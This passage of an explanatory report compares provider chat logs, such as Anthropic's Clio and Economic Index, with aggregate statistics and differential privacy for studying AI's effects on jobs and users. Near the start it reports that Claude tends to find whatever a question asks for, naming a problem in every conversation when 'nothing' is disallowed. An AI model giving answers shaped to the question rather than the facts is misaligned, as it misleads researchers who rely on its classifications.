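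Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that these tests covered only questions about a conversation's topic, not questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt. Claude also tends to find whatever a question asks for. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will name a problem in every one. Anthropic therefore advises against using Clio's groups to estimate how common a harm is.

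The usage results in the 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues leave out business customers, companies that connect their own software to Claude, and customers whose contracts forbid keeping data. To test Clio's privacy protections, the researchers had an AI model look for private information at each stage of an analysis of 5,000 consumer conversations. The model found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65% of invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio. They argue that Anthropic's later privacy audit did not rule out such attacks.

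Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with fewer privacy protections. These searches have no minimum group size. The usual minimum would filter out the conversations of a lone user planning something dangerous. Authorised staff can also trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. In one case, staff noticed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

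### What providers publish about usage

Anthropic uses Clio to produce its Economic Index, which matches conversations to the US government's list of tasks and adds them up by occupation. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes five releases covering December 2024 to February 2026, the last three of which report consumer and business use separately. The index classifies the task requested, not the user's occupation, so an accountant's request for help with a computer program counts towards programming.

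OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports results for five broad groups of occupations. In the figures that Yin and Ogut reproduce, work accounted for 57% of ChatGPT use among people in computing jobs and 40% among those in office, sales and manual jobs. Five groups are too few for most employment studies, which compare hundreds of occupations.

According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company let three outside groups choose their own research questions in spring 2026. The groups were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic ran Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations for each group and shared only the aggregated results. Its contracts allowed it to review the groups' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy,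 but not to block unflattering findings.

The Stanford lab found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. METR is studying how much time coding tools save. It has Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compares this with the time it actually took. Claude's estimate serves as the counterfactual in place of a comparison group. METR found that such estimates were correlated with the times developers had taken in an earlier study. But they could still all be twice as long as they should be, which would double the apparent speed-up. METR's early finding that newer models save more time would still hold if the error was equally large for old and new models.

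The outside groups could not check their results against the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its users are more likely than Claude's to be chatting casually or writing fiction. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford lab's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude. It also redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the other categories in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards.

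Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed. Anthropic still had considerable control, because it chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which data to share. It describes the process as slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

### Using logs to study jobs

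Labour economists increasingly use providers' logs to measure which occupations are exposed to AI. Yin and Ogut tested how much the results depend on which provider the logs come from. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of American employment, but their tasks account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business traffic. Food preparation jobs make up 8.8% of employment, and their tasks account for 0.7% of consumer conversations.

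The study used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed occupations before and after 2022, drawing on a government survey with 13.1 million observations of workers from 2015 to 2024, and repeated the analysis with different exposure measures. The table gives the estimated change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for an exposure score one standard deviation higher. The combined measure, which Anthropic published, multiplies how much AI could help with each task by how often the task appears in Claude conversations.

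| Source of the exposure measure | Estimate | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer conversations, December 2024 | −0.116 | |
| Claude consumer conversations, August 2025 | −0.163 | |
| Claude consumer conversations, February 2026 | −0.222 | |
| Claude business traffic, August 2025 | −0.144 | |
| Claude business traffic, February 2026 | −0.152 | |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 |
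| Anthropic's combined measure | −0.139 | −0.010 |

Before reweighting, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest, and both come from Claude consumer conversations, 14 months apart. Yin and Ogut attribute most of the change to new kinds of users, especially after Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code. Part of the change may also come from the releases covering different occupations, which makes the number of observations in the regressions vary from 8.6 to 12.3 million. When the researchers rebuilt the combined measure with each release, the estimate moved the other way, from −0.113 to −0.083.

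They also found that consumer and business data can give estimates with opposite signs. With the combined measure, the consumer estimates range from −0.098 to −0.076 and the business estimates from +0.015 to +0.055. However, none of the business estimates is distinguishable from zero, and with plain conversation shares both kinds of data give negative estimates. The evidence is stronger for a gap between the consumer and business estimates than for a difference in sign. In the latest release the gap is 0.13 points, about twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

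### Reweighting to the workforce

Yin and Ogut's correction starts from how heavily each occupation features in the logs:

representation = share of conversations ÷ share of employment

corrected exposure = measured exposure ÷ representation

For computing jobs as a whole, representation is 32.3 ÷ 3.4 = 9.5, so the correction divides their measured exposure by 9.5. For food preparation, it is 0.7 ÷ 8.8 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.08 multiplies exposure by about 12.5. The correction shrinks the employment estimate by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for the combined measure. In a separate regression, Anthropic's economists had found that projected employment growth over the next ten years is 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure. Reweighting reduces this difference by 45%, to 0.38 points.

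The correction cannot remove a second kind of selection, in which tasks within an occupation workers use Claude for. Lawyers may use it to draft letters but not to prepare witnesses, and no survey records how workers divide their time in enough detail to adjust for this. Yin and Ogut assume that this selection biases the estimate in the same direction as the over-representation of some occupations, and that the true effect lies between the original and corrected estimates. For the combined measure, that would mean a fall of between 0.01 and 0.14 points. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested with existing data.

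The correction probably removes too much. Computing tasks are over-represented partly because programmers prefer Claude to its rivals, which is a bias, and partly because they use AI more than most people, which is part of what the researchers want to measure. In a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 48% of people in computing jobs had used generative AI at work in the past month, compared with 12% in a group of service jobs that includes food preparation, a ratio of 4. Relative to employment, computing tasks appear in Claude conversations about 120 times as often as food preparation tasks. Some of the difference between the two ratios is bias, but dividing by representation treats all of it as bias.

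Yin and Ogut note that applying the correction to plain conversation shares returns each occupation's share of employment. That number contains no information about AI. Applying the correction to the combined measure moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking, at least partly because there are so many of them.

The paper's algebra also conflicts with its range. It assumes that measured exposure is related to employment only through true exposure, so the estimate per standard deviation equals the true effect multiplied by the correlation between measured and true exposure. Since that correlation cannot exceed 1, the true effect would, apart from chance, be at least as large as the larger estimate. The original estimate can be too large only if the logs also reflect something else that affects jobs. The end of the technology hiring boom is an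 obvious candidate, since it hit the computing jobs that dominate the logs.

None of these estimates reliably measures AI's effect on employment, and Yin and Ogut do not present their range as a causal estimate. Their checks on trends before ChatGPT also conflict. They report that none of seven measures showed significantly different trends in one test, but six of ten did in a later test.

The study is much more convincing as a warning about the scores themselves. In 14 months, 42% of occupations moved to a different quartile of the Claude ranking, although most jobs can hardly have changed in that time. Such shifts could affect any study that relies on Claude data, including the American payroll study's evidence on automation. They could also affect policy. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, the log-based ranking sent $3.9 billion to well-paid occupations in which most workers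 are graduates. Reweighting moved that money towards middle-wage jobs.

### Asking workers instead

Surveys reach people who use several AI products, run a private model or use no AI. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher compared the tasks workers said they used AI for with the tasks providers had identified in chats. Yin and Ogut report that the correlation between the two was below 0.4. The most common 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of use in the chat data but 19% in the survey.

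Much of the disagreement comes from matching chats to a list of tasks. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats fall under "edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations employing only 1.6% of workers. A nurse who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a report is probably doing a nurse's paperwork, but the software classifies the chat only as editing. This error differs from the one Yin and Ogut correct, and reweighting occupations does not fix it.

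The survey has weaknesses too. Workers have to remember what they used AI for, and the sample comes from an online panel rather than a random selection of the workforce. There are also too few respondents to cover every occupation, so Yin and Ogut could include only 270 occupations when they used the survey in the regression on projected job growth. More exposed occupations had projected growth 1.67 percentage points higher, the opposite of Anthropic's result. A worker survey better measures how many people use AI in each occupation, but it does not establish which occupations AI threatens.

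### When totals expose people

Aggregate data are less intrusive than logs, but they can still reveal facts about individuals when groups are small. Suppose a school reports that ten pupils averaged 61 in an exam and then, after one pupil leaves, that the other nine averaged 60. Anyone can calculate that the pupil who left scored 70 (10 × 61 − 9 × 60). A figure can also expose a whole group. If every member of a small congregation has used a chatbot for debt advice, publishing a figure of 100% reveals this about each of them.

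The usual protection is suppression, or leaving out figures for small groups. This can fail when the remaining figures add up to a known total. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, so exactly one must have shown high frustration. Suppression also makes studies of AI's effects less accurate, because it first removes the places with the fewest users, which are often the best comparison group.

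Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system like Clio around it, because Clio's protection depends on an AI model following instructions to omit private details, and nobody can prove that the next model will do so. Differential privacy guarantees that, for any possible result,

probability with a conversation included ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

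and the same with "included" and "without" swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including someone's conversation can make a published result at most about 11% more likely, so the result says very little about whether that conversation was there.

For a simple count, this takes noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε, or 14 when ε is 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 almost useless. The noise also shrinks estimates of AI's effects. If the number of users varies between towns with a standard deviation of 30, the estimate from a regression on the noisy counts will be only 30² ÷ (30² + 14²) ≈ 82% of the true effect. But the provider can publish how much noise it added, so a researcher can correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.82. Researchers can't make this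 correction with web searches, because the size of the error is unknown.

Protecting text removes more detail. URANIA adds noise to the centre and size of each group and drops groups that appear too small. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords from a fixed list. URANIA adds more noise before selecting each group's most common keywords, and the AI model that describes the group receives only those. Occasionally, noise makes an empty group appear large enough to keep, and it is described using random keywords. The privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has many. For someone with 20 conversations, an ε of 0.1 becomes 2, which means that including their data can make a result up to about 7.4 times as likely, instead of 1.1 times.

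### How the two approaches compare

| | Provider logs | Aggregate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to weeks | Weeks for web traffic, often a year or more for exams and deaths |
| People who don't use AI | Missing | Included |
| Models on private machines | Missing | Included in the outcome, but hard to separate from other AI use |
| Effect compared with no AI | Only with an experiment or a comparison group | Yes, if assumptions such as parallel trends hold |
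| Rare misuse | Visible if staff search individual accounts | Almost never visible |
| Which provider is responsible | Known | Usually unknown, except after one product's launch, ban or outage |
| Outside checking | Needs the provider's permission | Open to anyone if the data are public |
| Intrusion | Software processes private conversations, and staff may read some | No one reads conversations, but small groups can expose people |

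Provider logs show what people do with AI, which is the best argument for using them. Suppose students in two towns each spend 10,000 hours a month with chatbots, but students in one town ask for explanations and those in the other ask for finished essays. A provider can tell the towns apart from its logs, which is impossible with a regression on hours. It can also notice a new kind of fraud within days, long before crime figures change. A provider that randomly gives a new feature to some users can compare their later conversations with everyone else's, which removes the need to assume parallel trends. Its usage data would also make estimates of the effect per user more accurate.

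The main argument against relying on provider logs is that they may omit the people who matter most. Suppose a translation agency replaces its staff with an AI system. The translators stop asking Claude about translations, so consumer logs show only a small decline in one kind of task. Yin and Ogut conclude that logs show AI helping its users more directly than they show it replacing workers. Unhappy users can also drop out of the logs. If 80 users of a companion app rate their mood at 6 and 20 rate it at 2, the average is 5.2. If those 20 quit the app, the average rises to 6, even though nobody feels better. Criminals who expect a provider to search its logs can switch to an open-weight model on their own computers.

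Relying on logs would also leave the companies in control of the evidence about their own products, because they decide what to keep, which questions to allow and who may see the answers. A government can reasonably use logs to find misuse and to learn how people use AI, but it should not accept them as proof that a product benefits its users, let alone everyone else.

### What researchers and governments ask for

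Providers publish only part of what they know. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 providers report on the effects of their models. It found more public information than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but not enough to tell how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The report also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which doesn't help outside researchers.

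Governments have not settled what to measure. Rao and colleagues found that experts lacked agreed measures of AI's large-scale effects, and that incident databases can miss a harm spread thinly across thousands of people. To keep their report manageable, they left out economic trends and other indicators of how society is changing, which aggregate methods are designed to study.

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect these kinds of evidence. They think identifying AI's effects requires information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. The usage totals they propose would show how much people use AI, which researchers studying exams, jobs and websites have mostly had to guess.

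To be useful for this, the totals would need to cover business as well as consumer use, distinguish broad types of use and keep the same definitions from one release to the next. Weekly figures for 50 states, five types of use and five providers would come to 65,000 numbers a year. Differential privacy could protect them, although the privacy loss adds up with each release. If a provider counts each user once a week, under one type of use, and wants a total ε of 1 for the year, each weekly figure gets an ε of 1/52 and noise with a standard deviation of about 74. That much noise would be negligible in a state where 100,000 people use a product for schoolwork, but it would obscure almost any count for a village.
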